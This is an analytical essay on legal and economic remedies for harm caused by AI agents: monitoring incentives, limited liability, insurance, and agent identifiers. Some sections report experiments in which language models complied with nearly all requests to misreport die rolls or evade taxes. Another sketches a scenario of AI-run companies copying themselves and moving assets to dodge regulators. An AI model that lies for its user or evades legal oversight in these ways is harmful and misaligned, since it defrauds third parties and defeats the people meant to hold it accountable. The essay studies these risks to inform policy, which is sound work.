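The argument depends on the difference between preventing wrongs and detecting them. A drug company that is liable for every illicit sale of its painkillers has a good reason to tighten security at its warehouse. When a securities firm records its brokers' phone calls, however, it deters some fraud but also preserves evidence of any fraud that still happens, and prosecutors can demand the recordings. In the Princeton Newport case, the government used the firm's own trading records and taped calls.

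In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees commit a wrong if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect each wrong with a probability of 1/5. With monitoring, only three do, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. If F is the fine for each detected wrong and M is the cost of monitoring, the company expects to pay:

- without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F
- with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F + M = 1.5F + M

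Monitoring prevents two wrongs, yet it costs the company more than doing nothing. A higher fine only widens the gap.

The proposed solution is a high fine that is reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Suppose each wrong does $100,000 of harm, and monitoring costs $50,000 and prevents $200,000 of harm. Monitoring is then worth its cost.

| Rule | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring |
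|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, $200,000 fine | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| Strict liability, $400,000 fine | $400,000 | $650,000 |
| $400,000 fine, but nothing if the company monitors | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| $400,000 fine, cut to $200,000 if the company monitors | $400,000 | $350,000 |

Under strict liability, the company is better off not monitoring. Complete forgiveness gets it to monitor, but then it pays only the $50,000 monitoring cost while its employees still do $300,000 of harm, so it has too little reason to prevent those wrongs or cut back on the risky business. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour a reduced fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, which here is $100,000 ÷ 1/2, or $200,000. The company then monitors, and its expected cost equals the remaining $300,000 of harm plus the $50,000 for monitoring.

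Reducing penalties for companies that monitor requires courts to know what adequate monitoring looks like. Arlen and Kraakman reply that even a badly defined duty to monitor will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability may produce none. Setting the right reduction is harder. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have reduced fines for American companies with compliance programmes, but Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the guidelines did not create the right incentives to monitor and report.

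### Monitoring AI agents

Recording deters brokers because they fear being caught. An AI agent has no job or savings to lose, so a log that nobody reads until later may not deter it at all. If all five wrongs still happen and the log raises the probability of detection from 1/5 to 1/2, the expected fine rises from F to 2.5F. When logs are only read later, Arlen's problem is worse with AI agents than with employees.

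But monitoring can also prevent harm, because a company can use it to interrupt an AI agent. If an alert cuts off the trading company's sub-agent after 200 requests, the other firm's ordering system doesn't crash and nobody has a claim. A company that discovers a fault can also change the settings of every copy the same day, which it can't do with employees. Strict liability gives a solvent company good reason to do both, but it is a poor way to get companies to keep old logs, search them and report what they find.

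Lawsuits followed within months after OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported such incidents, but they are under close public scrutiny. A small trading company isn't, and it can usually delete its old logs if nobody has complained.

A legislature could apply Arlen and Kraakman's remedy by reducing public fines for companies that keep their AI agents' logs for a set period, search them and report incidents quickly. It could leave damages unchanged so that the discount doesn't reduce what the victim receives. The discount would then matter only where fines are a large part of what the company stands to lose, and for a flooded ordering system, most of that loss would probably be damages.

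### Letting someone else make the selfish choice

The economic models assume that people delegate to get work done. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, tested whether people also delegate to avoid feeling responsible. In three laboratory experiments, some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired someone to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when a hired person decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants who wanted to keep more money didn't have to tell the hired person to share less, because they could choose someone who already did.

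Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied how the victims of an unfair choice react. In each group of four, one participant could choose a fair split, which gave everyone five points, or an unfair one, which gave that participant and a second participant nine points each and the two recipients one point each. The first participant could also delegate the choice to the second. Recipients could then pay to punish the others. Delegation shifted much of the blame to the person who made the final choice, and avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating.

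### Asking an AI system to cheat

The intermediary in both of these studies was human. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people delegated to software. The first experiments used a standard honesty test in which participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported them for money, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. An honest report paid 35 cents, and claiming ten sixes paid 60.

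In one experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. In another, with 801 people, about half of those who could delegate chose to. The two experiments had nearly the same results.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter each roll | About 95% |
| A program that follows rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
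| A program that learns from examples | Choose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People asked for lies more often when they could do so less explicitly. Köbis and colleagues had predicted the low honesty in the bottom two rows, because examples and goals let people profit from cheating without spelling it out. They had not predicted the fall from 95% to 75%, since a rule such as "report a six when the roll is a one" obviously calls for a lie.

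The dial may exaggerate the effect somewhat. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so moving it one notch away from accuracy counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the dial's labels.

People usually instruct an AI agent in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues next had 390 participants write instructions for a person and for a chatbot. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for a person and those written for a chatbot. Another 975 people then carried out the instructions, and could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted. When the writer wanted as much cheating as possible, people complied roughly 40% of the time and AI models about 95%.

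The gap was smaller in a second test, modelled on tax evasion. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then told a person or an AI model how much of it to declare. The experimenters took 35% of the declared income as a "tax" for the Red Cross. Among the 695 participants analysed, the average share of income they wanted declared was 82.9% when they instructed a model and 85.0% when they instructed a person. When the instructions called for declaring nothing, models declared nothing 61% of the time and people 26%. Both declared the full income in 35% of these cases. People declared part of the income in the other 39%, and models in the other 4%.

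The researchers also tried adding warnings to the die-roll test. Without warnings, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity made GPT-4, the oldest of the four, answer honestly most of the time. The other three mostly kept cheating unless the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's message. A company that relied on such bans would have to anticipate each kind of dishonesty.

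All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a 2026 model would comply. The results on what people ask for should stay relevant longer, because they depend less on the model. The trading company's owner may never tell an AI agent to lie to suppliers about rival quotes, but telling it to "get the lowest price, whatever it takes" works much like the dial.

### Whether small stakes matter

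The die-roll test may help predict behavior in business even though a participant could gain only 25 cents by cheating, because the size of the payoff seems to matter less than one would expect. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this kind in 2019 and found that people's reports changed little as the possible payoff rose from a few cents to about $50. Köbis and colleagues also cite research in which cheating in such tests predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. Everyone in their own experiment faced the same stakes, so the stakes cannot explain why honesty fell from 95% to 15% between groups.

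The objection applies more strongly to the comparison between human and AI helpers. A person who refused to cheat in the die-roll test gave up at most 50 cents, but an employee who refuses an order may lose their job. Real employees probably comply more often than these volunteers did, which would narrow the gap with AI models. Real companies also face lawsuits, customers who can leave and employees who may object, so the 15% figure is not a forecast of how many of them would stay honest.

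### When nobody can punish the intermediary

In the die-roll test, nobody threatened to punish the human helpers for lying. Some refused even though it left them worse off, presumably because they thought cheating was wrong. The difference in compliance therefore doesn't depend on whether the helper can be punished, and it can carry over to AI agents. So incentives aimed at AI agents themselves, even if they worked, would not necessarily replace a human employee's scruples.

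Bartling and Fischbacher's finding is harder to apply to AI agents, because their recipients could punish the person who had made the choice, and with an AI agent there is no such person. In a laboratory experiment published in 2022, Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily when they delegated to a machine than when they delegated to a person. One might have expected the opposite, with the blame returning to whoever delegated because there was nobody else to punish.

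Courts don't have to follow that instinct. Under the tool theory and California's AB 316, using an AI agent gives a company little protection against a lawsuit, at least if the company can pay and its owners can't rely on its limited liability. But customers may still be less angry at the owner because an agent acted, and the owner may feel less guilty.

Hamman and colleagues' result applies to AI agents if people choose them the way the study's participants chose human ones. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants pick a helper based on its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest helpers and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. This matters even if an AI agent doesn't want the job, because its developer wants to sell it. A developer whose AI agent refused to mislead suppliers could lose the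 trading company's business to one whose AI agent got cheaper paper.

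## Limited liability and companies that cannot pay

Sykes's case for making a company pay for harm done on its behalf works best when the company has enough money to pay. The trading company owns only $100,000, and its AI agent can cause a $1 million loss. A court can order the company to pay the full amount, but the victim will collect at most $100,000, and limited liability ordinarily stops the victim from claiming the rest from the company's owner.

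### What the owner stands to lose

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court may order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects people who might cause harm. Someone with $30,000 treats possible damages of $100,000 the same as damages of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Suppose the law makes the trading company pay for any loss its AI agent causes, however careful the company was. Without the precaution, the company has a 5% chance of losing its $100,000, an expected cost of $5,000 a year. The precaution lowers the chance to 1% and the expected cost to $1,000. This saves the owner $4,000, but the precaution costs $10,000. The owner therefore doesn't buy it, even though it would lower expected harm by $40,000.

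The saving is 4% of whatever the owner can lose, up to the full $1 million, so it reaches $10,000 once $250,000 is at stake. The company doesn't have to be able to pay the whole loss, because this precaution is cheap compared with the harm it prevents.

A shortage of assets also affects whether the company uses the AI agent at all. Suppose again that the agent saves the company $15,000 a year compared with a safe alternative. Even with the precaution, the agent's total cost to everyone is $20,000 a year, so the company ought to choose the alternative.

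| What the owner can lose | Owner's expected cost without the precaution | Owner's expected cost with it | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 | Uses the AI agent without the precaution |
| $300,000 | $15,000 | $13,000 | Uses the AI agent with the precaution |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $20,000 | Uses the safe alternative |

An owner with $300,000 at stake takes enough care but still uses an AI agent that does more harm than good. The owner would switch to the safe alternative only if more than $500,000 were at stake.

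Shavell found that too little care is less of a problem under negligence, because a careful defendant owes nothing. For the trading company, the precaution would save the full $5,000 and would be worth buying once the company held $200,000, rather than $250,000. With $100,000, the owner still wouldn't buy it.

These figures assume that the owner cares only about the average financial result, has no insurance, and pays for the precaution with money other than the company's $100,000. The last assumption hardly matters, because the threshold would be $247,500 if the company paid from its own assets. The figures also leave out the customers the company might lose after an accident and the owner's wish not to hurt anyone, either of which could be enough to make a real owner take care.

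### Ten companies instead of one

Now suppose the owner divides the business and the $100,000 equally among ten companies, each with its own copy of the AI agent. Each company places a tenth of the orders, so its chance of causing the loss is 0.5%, or 0.1% if it pays $1,000 for its share of the precaution. The loss is still $1 million, because a copy that places fewer orders can still crash another firm's system. But the victim can collect only $10,000 from the company responsible.

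The precaution saves each company 0.4% of $10,000, which is $40. The ten companies together save $400, although the precaution still costs $10,000 and prevents $40,000 of harm. With n companies, the total saving is $4,000 ÷ n.

This result depends on the accidents staying the same size. If each of the ten companies instead had a 5% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, the expected harm would be the same, but the precaution would again save the owner $4,000. Splitting a business therefore most weakens the incentive to take care when the business causes rare, very large losses.

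### Why the law protects owners

When owners were liable for all of a company's debts, people were unlikely to invest in one unless they could control how it was run. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies therefore rarely had more than a few owners and struggled to raise money for large ventures. Limited liability lets people invest in businesses they don't control.

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel set out the economic case for limited liability in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985). Shareholders who can lose only their investment don't have to watch the managers as closely. They also don't have to check how rich the other shareholders are, as they would if creditors could pursue whichever shareholder had the most money. They can safely spread their savings over many companies, and shares are easy to trade because they are worth the same to rich and poor buyers.

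Lenders and suppliers can protect themselves against a small company that may be unable to pay. A bank can charge the company more interest or ask the owner to guarantee the loan personally, and a supplier can demand payment in advance. But if the company's AI agent crashes a stranger's ordering system, the stranger had no chance to negotiate such protections beforehand.

For this reason, Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1991 that limited liability should not apply to torts. Shareholders would owe any damages the company could not pay, in proportion to their shares, so someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the shortfall, however poor the other shareholders were. This answers much of Easterbrook and Fischel's argument about shareholders having to check each other's wealth. Joseph Grundfest replied in 1992 that shares in dangerous companies would move to investors whom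 victims could not easily reach, such as foreigners. California made shareholders liable in proportion to their shares until 1931, but American states have not adopted Hansmann and Kraakman's plan.

Limited liability is harder to justify for the trading company's owner than for someone with a few shares in an airline. The owner already controls the company, which has no other shareholders to monitor and no market in its shares. Limited liability may still encourage people to start businesses, because they won't lose their homes if the business fails. That is a good reason to protect the owner from a supplier who chose to give credit, but it doesn't explain why strangers who never chose to deal with the company should bear the losses it causes them.

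### When courts pierce the veil

Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts despite limited liability, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The tests vary by state, but judges usually ask whether the company was just the owner's "alter ego" and whether the owner used it to commit fraud or cause injustice. Owners risk this if they pay personal bills from the company's account, keep no proper records or lie to creditors about its finances.

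Jonathan Macey and Joshua Mitts concluded in 2014 that courts hardly ever pierce the corporate veil solely because a company has too little money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton was a shareholder, each of which owned two taxis and carried the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. The state's highest court held that these facts did not make Carlton personally liable, and that if the minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. The court let the pedestrian amend the complaint, and the amended version survived a motion to dismiss.

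Robert Thompson made the first large count of cases in which courts were asked to pierce the corporate veil in 1991. In roughly 1,600 reported decisions, courts did so about 40% of the time, but never against the shareholders of a public company. They pierced the veil more often in contract cases (about 42%) than in tort cases (about 31%), although contract creditors, unlike tort victims, can protect themselves. In 2010, Peter Oh examined about 2,900 cases and found a rate of nearly half, slightly higher in tort than in contract. John Matheson found a rate of just under a third in cases from 1990 to 2008.

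These rates cover only claims that reached a reported decision. Many victims settle before then or never sue an owner, so a 40% success rate in court doesn't mean that 40% of unpaid victims get their money.

AI agents could make veil piercing rarer under the present tests. Human owners often mix their companies' money because keeping separate accounts and minutes is a nuisance. Software could keep flawless records for ten companies at almost no cost, so a claimant would lose some of the usual evidence that the companies were really one business. Arbel and colleagues propose an algorithmic corporation whose owners could lose no more than their stake, but they want courts to develop the rules on human responsibility "aggressively". They argue that courts should have little tolerance for abuses of the corporate form because AI systems are opaque and new entities are easy to create.

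### Pollution after *Bestfoods*

The best evidence on whether owners take less care when limited liability protects them comes from factories. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes the "owners or operators" of toxic sites pay to clean them up, at an average cost of $43 million. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. In seven of the eleven numbered circuits (the regions these courts cover), a parent could be liable as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some circuits, if it only had the power to do so. In the other four, a parent was liable only if a court pierced the corporate veil.

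The Supreme Court settled the question in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* explains that a parent is directly liable only if it runs the operations related to pollution. Taking an active part in the subsidiary's general affairs is not enough. The decision gave parents new protection in seven circuits and changed little in the other four.

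Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They compared plants in the two groups of circuits from 1994 to 2003, using reports that plants file with the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 6,953 parent companies, and the main comparison was between plants with the same parent. In the five years after the decision, ground pollution rose by 5–9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others. Independent plants, which have no parent to protect, showed no such increase, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes is unlikely to explain the rise.

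The extra pollution came from weaker precautions. Newly protected plants made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their production processes, but Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment. The rise in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, which fits Shavell's theory because a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary cannot pay.

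The study has limits. Plants report their own emissions, though they face penalties for false reports. Within subgroups such as the slow payers, the newly protected plants differed from the others in several ways, so Akey and Appel advise caution about the results for those subgroups. The study did not calculate whether the extra harm outweighed the savings. The decision also protected parent companies, whereas the trading company's owner is a human, who may care more about reputation.

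The 5–9% figure can't be applied to AI agents. Other environmental laws still restricted what these plants could dump, and a company that uses an AI agent to buy paper faces few comparable rules. But the trading company's $10,000 precaution closely resembles the costs the plants cut, because the company can drop it without changing how much it sells.

### Companies that cost almost nothing to create

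An AI-run business may be less expensive to divide into ten companies than a polluting plant. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, models what would happen if AI systems became legal persons with limited liability, and Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises the results. Because such entities would cost almost nothing to create, their owners could spread a business over many of them, each with very little capital. Zucca finds that capital requirements for each entity would then become ineffective. The owners would keep most of their protection from liability even if each entity contained a few units of the business instead of one.

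The extreme case is an entity with no assets. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim damages from the car, which *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) calls "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing.

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, have studied "machine corporations", which are companies run by software (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). In their scenario, thousands of these companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one, the group files legal challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and sets up new companies to hold them.

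Humans already use most of these tactics. Courts can often reverse a transfer that a debtor makes to cheat its creditors, but the creditor has to trace the money and sue whoever received it. Each new company adds to that work. If software can create and run companies for a few dollars each, the group can add them faster than a creditor can sue.

Shavell listed criminal punishment among the remedies for the judgment-proof problem because people with little money still fear prison. Hoel and Aguirre's second argument is that prison cannot deter a company with no human in charge. Such a company would face a fine or dissolution at worst, so it could break the law whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine. This applies more to future companies than to present ones, since the trading company's owner can still go to prison for crimes the owner intends.

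The scenario is a warning about what could happen, and those who wrote it favour restrictions. They want the law to require that an identifiable person really controls each company and answers for its conduct. Markovic reports that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that person. They also don't know how far one country can restrict companies formed in another.

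### One model behind many companies

Zucca's second concern is that many AI entities run on the same model, so one defect can cause harm through all of them at once. This makes the losses much harder to insure.

Suppose 1,000 companies like the trading company take the precaution, and each has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year. It can charge each company $10,000 to collect the $10 million it needs for an average year, and a modest reserve covers years with more claims.

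Now suppose that all the accidents come from one defect in the model, which has a 1% chance of appearing in any year. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there are no claims, and in the other there are 1,000 claims totaling $1 billion. An insurer with a modest reserve would fail that year, so it would be as judgment-proof as its customers.

Rules on insurers' capital may not prevent this. European insurers must hold enough capital to stay solvent over the next year with 99.5% probability, which covers all but the worst year in 200. If the shared defect were expected only once in 250 years, an insurer could meet this standard without holding anything extra for it. The insurer would also have little reason to pay for preventing a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Zucca's third concern is that such rules can leave almost no reward for preventing rare,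 shared failures.

The developer is the company best able to fix the defect. Zucca compares the developer to a lender that bundles its loans and sells them to investors, who then bear the loss if borrowers don't repay. Since the 2008 financial crisis, American and European rules have generally made such lenders keep at least 5% of the risk. In this comparison, the victims are in the investors' position, except that they never chose the risk and cannot charge for it.

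A 5% share would be far too small here. In the billion-dollar year, the 1,000 companies could together pay $100 million, leaving $900 million unpaid. A developer that owed 5% of that shortfall would pay $45 million. Removing the defect would save the developer 1% of that, or $450,000 a year, while preventing $10 million of expected harm, so it would not spend even $1 million a year on a fix. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of what the deployers cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work the developer does, it should bear the full harm that its defects cause.

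### Which remedies still work

A minimum capital rule keeps companies with too little to lose from using AI agents. If the trading company had to hold $250,000, the precaution would be worth its cost. But the rule would exclude some useful businesses. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars in losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A $2 million requirement would shut out operators who would willingly pay that $100,000. Shavell shows that the best requirement is therefore always lower than the possible harm.

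Whether a capital rule still works when an owner splits a business into smaller companies depends on how the legislature writes it. If the requirement shrinks with the size of the business, ten small companies can meet it with the same money as one large one, and the owner again has little at stake in any accident. If every company needs $250,000 regardless of size, the owner needs $2.5 million for ten. Each company's share of the precaution then saves $1,000, which is what it costs. Such a rule would make creating many companies expensive, but it would also keep many honest small businesses from using AI agents. A draft bill in Delaware has its own capital rule for AI-run companies.

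Insurance lets a small company bear the cost of its risks without owning $1 million. The trading company wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that it would otherwise leave to the victims. If the law requires full cover and the insurer can check the precaution, a fair premium is $50,000 without the precaution and $10,000 with it. Taking the precaution then saves the company $40,000 in premiums. The company also bears the full $20,000 cost of using the AI agent, so it chooses the safe alternative. The owner gains nothing by splitting the business into ten companies, because each needs $1 million of cover and they pay the same premiums in total. A low minimum like the one in *Walkovszky* doesn't have this effect.

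Compulsory insurance can weaken the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot tell who is careful. A fully insured company then pays the same premium whether or not it takes precautions, so it has no financial reason to take them. Partial cover can weaken incentives too. In one of Shavell's examples, someone with $200,000 could face a $1 million claim and pays $30,000 for insurance that covers only part of it. An accident would bankrupt them with or without the insurance, but after paying the premium they have only $170,000 to lose. In such cases, a capital rule may work better. Insurers could check an AI agent's spending limits and logs more easily than a human employee's habits, but they may struggle to judge a new model with no claims history.

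Shavell also distinguishes between harm to strangers and harm to a company's own customers. Customers who understand the risk can pay less or go elsewhere, so requiring the company to carry insurance or hold capital for their benefit tends to do more harm than good. The case for either requirement is strongest for accidents that harm strangers, like the flooded ordering system.

Making owners liable adds their personal wealth to what the company can lose. If the trading company's owner has $150,000 in savings, the total reaches $250,000, and the precaution is just worth buying. The number of companies makes no difference, because the same person answers for all of them. According to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), Argentina's bill on AI-run companies takes this approach by requiring a human promoter with unlimited liability. Owner liability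 works badly if the person who signs the papers has little money, or if an anonymous shell company hides the real owner.

Zucca's milder proposal is to combine the liability of all entities under common control. A victim of one of the ten companies could then claim the whole $100,000. That would raise the total saving from $400 back to $4,000, its level before the split, but the precaution still wouldn't be worth buying.

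| Remedy | If the owner splits the business | If one defect strikes every company |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital that shrinks with the business | Fails | Pays little, but each company's money is separate |
| The same high minimum for every company | Works | Still works, because each company has its own capital |
| Compulsory insurance for the full loss | Works if the insurer can check care | Fails unless the insurer can pay every claim at once |
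| Combined liability under common control | Restores only what was at stake before | One pool of money has to cover all the owner's companies |
| Unlimited owner liability | Works up to the owner's wealth | The owner's wealth has to cover every claim |
| Developer liability | Works | Works if the developer can pay |

A regulator could also order companies to take the precaution. The order wouldn't depend on what a company owns, so splitting wouldn't weaken it. But the regulator would have to know which precautions are worth their cost, and, as Shavell points out, a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. The trading company would spend $10,000 on the precaution and keep using the AI agent.

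Developer liability works best for a shared defect, because the developer can fix the model for everyone and its liability doesn't depend on how many companies use the model. It does less to stop an owner from giving a sound AI agent a reckless spending limit, so deployers need their own reasons to be careful. It also works only if the developer can pay $1 billion, so Zucca wants developers to hold capital against such claims.

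A developer could try to limit its losses by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. Chemical companies may already do something similar. A study of 7,400 American businesses owned by the 67 largest chemical groups found the most polluting work in subsidiaries, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. A capital rule for developers would therefore have to count the whole corporate group, or the parent would have to guarantee the subsidiary's debts.

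## Agent identifiers and public registers

Compulsory insurance and owner liability help a victim only if the victim can find out whose AI agent caused the loss. An AI agent can use any name, like the program that approved the route in the home-network story. Engineers and lawyers have proposed identifiers for AI agents, and registers that list the agents and the people responsible for them. Most registers would need identifiers too, because a supplier has to match the software it is dealing with to an entry in the register.

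### An ID for each instance

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one interaction history. They chose such a small unit because two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. They compared the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history.

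The ID consists of an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string, with one part for the system and another for the instance. Attributes can be any other useful information. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest a system card (a document that describes the system and its test results), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They think an ID should perhaps identify the user only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company connects an AI system to critical infrastructure.

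In the basic version, the company that runs the AI system for its users issues the IDs. For the trading company, that would be the developer, assuming the model runs on the developer's servers. A supplier that receives an ID then has to establish four things:

- Nobody changed the ID on the way. The encrypted connections that websites already use take care of this.
- The claimed issuer really issued it. The issuer can sign the ID, and a trusted third party can confirm whose signature it is.
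- The ID belongs to the software that sent it. The issuer can bind the ID cryptographically to the AI agent's messages, so that an impostor cannot simply copy it.
- The issuer deserves trust. Cryptography cannot settle this, and Chan and colleagues leave it aside.

An honest issuer can still be wrong. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

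### One purchase, with IDs

Suppose the trading company's purchasing manager asks the AI agent for 500 boxes of paper for under $20,000.

1. The developer opens a session for the AI agent and gives it the ID P-17.
2. The AI agent starts a sub-agent to bargain with one supplier. The developer gives the sub-agent the ID P-18 and records P-17 as its parent.
3. The sub-agent sends its first message with P-18 attached. The supplier's software checks the developer's signature, finds no serious incidents and replies with a price.
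4. They agree on $15,000. The supplier stores P-18 with the order, and the sub-agent shuts down.

Suppose the supplier discovers that P-18 also sent the 90,000 price requests that crashed its ordering system. The supplier reports the ID to the developer, which finds P-17 and the trading company's account and can suspend the account. But the developer may refuse to name its customer without a court order, so the supplier may still not know whom to sue. If the developer does give a name, that name is only as reliable as the developer's check of the customer's identity when the customer opened the account.

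IDs are more useful when an AI agent causes trouble in several places. If forums, shops and search engines all report the same ID, the developer can see that one AI agent is responsible and shut it down.

Chan and colleagues also imagine a user whose AI agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call, and the police follow the parent links back to the user. The police might have found the user through internet addresses anyway, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs could save time.

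### Forged, borrowed and copied IDs

If the checks fail, an attacker's AI agent can pass for the trading company's agent. The company might then be falsely accused and lack the expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* takes the same approach to passwords and signed requests.

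A company can also lend its ID to someone else. The risk to its reputation should make it hesitate. But it can get around the check by having its own AI agent buy the goods and passing them on, as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager.

Developers can manage copies that stay on their own servers. If a user asks a model to answer again and then continues both conversations, the developer can give each branch its own ID and link both to the original. The link breaks if the user pastes the old conversation into a new session. A user can also combine models from two developers in a program on a private computer, without either developer seeing the combination. To catch such cases, developers would have to search their customers' conversations for similarities, which Chan and colleagues think may be justified only in high-stakes areas.

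Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger gap because people who run the models themselves have no provider to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt normally checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. A similar service could give an open-weight AI agent a stable label, but somebody would still have to verify the person behind it. Without such a service, a strict ID requirement would push people who run their own models towards the large AI companies.

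Partly for these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments. A payment service could slow down AI agents without IDs instead of refusing them, and governments could limit any ID requirement to acts such as large financial transactions.

### Identifiers that hide the name

An AI agent that shows the same ID everywhere is easy to track, much as advertising cookies let companies track a person from site to site. Sellers could combine their records to learn what the trading company buys and how much it will pay.

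In August 2026, 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies met to design an alternative. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe it in the online magazine AI Frontiers. The trading company would register its AI agent with a third-party registry, which would issue "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers". These codes link the AI agent to a responsible legal person without naming that person. In digital identity systems, "pairwise" means that each counterparty sees a different code. OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for logging in to websites, gives this as one way to compute such a code:

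code = H(counterparty, account, secret)

H is a hash function, and only the issuer knows the secret. The paper supplier always sees the same code, so it can recognise a returning customer. A furniture supplier sees a different code, so the two suppliers cannot tell from the codes that they share a customer.

Each counterparty would decide how much to check. The paper supplier might only confirm that the code is valid. A bank asked to move a large sum could request details from the AI agent's profile, such as which model it uses, what it may do, who approved those permissions and who its principal is.

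The registry can connect the code to the trading company, so it matters who can require it to do so. Hadfield and colleagues say that counterparties and third parties could trace the code by sending requests to the registry "as necessary". They also suggest that a neutral third party could hold sensitive data and release it only through due process of law, after the AI agent had caused harm. They do not say exactly when a request would be enough and when the victim would need a court. Requiring a court order protects the trading company from curious rivals, but it is too slow for a firm whose ordering system is failing. In such an emergency, the registry could forward the firm's complaint to the trading company without revealing the company's name.

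Pairwise codes also make it harder for victims to tell that they share an attacker. If an AI agent attacks ten firms, each firm sees a different code, and only the registry can link the attacks to the same agent. The registry can do so only if it collects complaints centrally, which would create a database of interest to hackers and governments.

Hadfield and colleagues argue that industry could adopt the scheme without new legislation. Voluntary registration would help suppliers choose between customers, but someone who plans to misuse an AI agent would have no reason to register.

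### Standards, products and drafts

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues judged the tools then available for managing AI agents largely insufficient. Technical work has moved quickly since then, but much of it has not been adopted as a standard.

| Work | Status | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP Message Signatures | Published in 2024 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards | Which key signed a web request |
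| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay | Payment networks' own schemes, announced in 2025 | That the network recognises the AI agent |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Industry specification, announced in 2025 | What the user authorised |
| Project on AI agents' identity at NIST, the US standards institute | Concept paper, published for comment in February 2026 | Nothing yet |
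| AGTP Identifier Chain | One person's draft, submitted to the IETF | Who owns the AI agent and what it did |

A signed record of what the user authorised could change the legal outcome when an AI agent overspends. If the supplier's software has read the trading company's $20,000 limit in a signed record, the supplier can hardly claim it believed the AI agent had authority to order $30,000 of paper.

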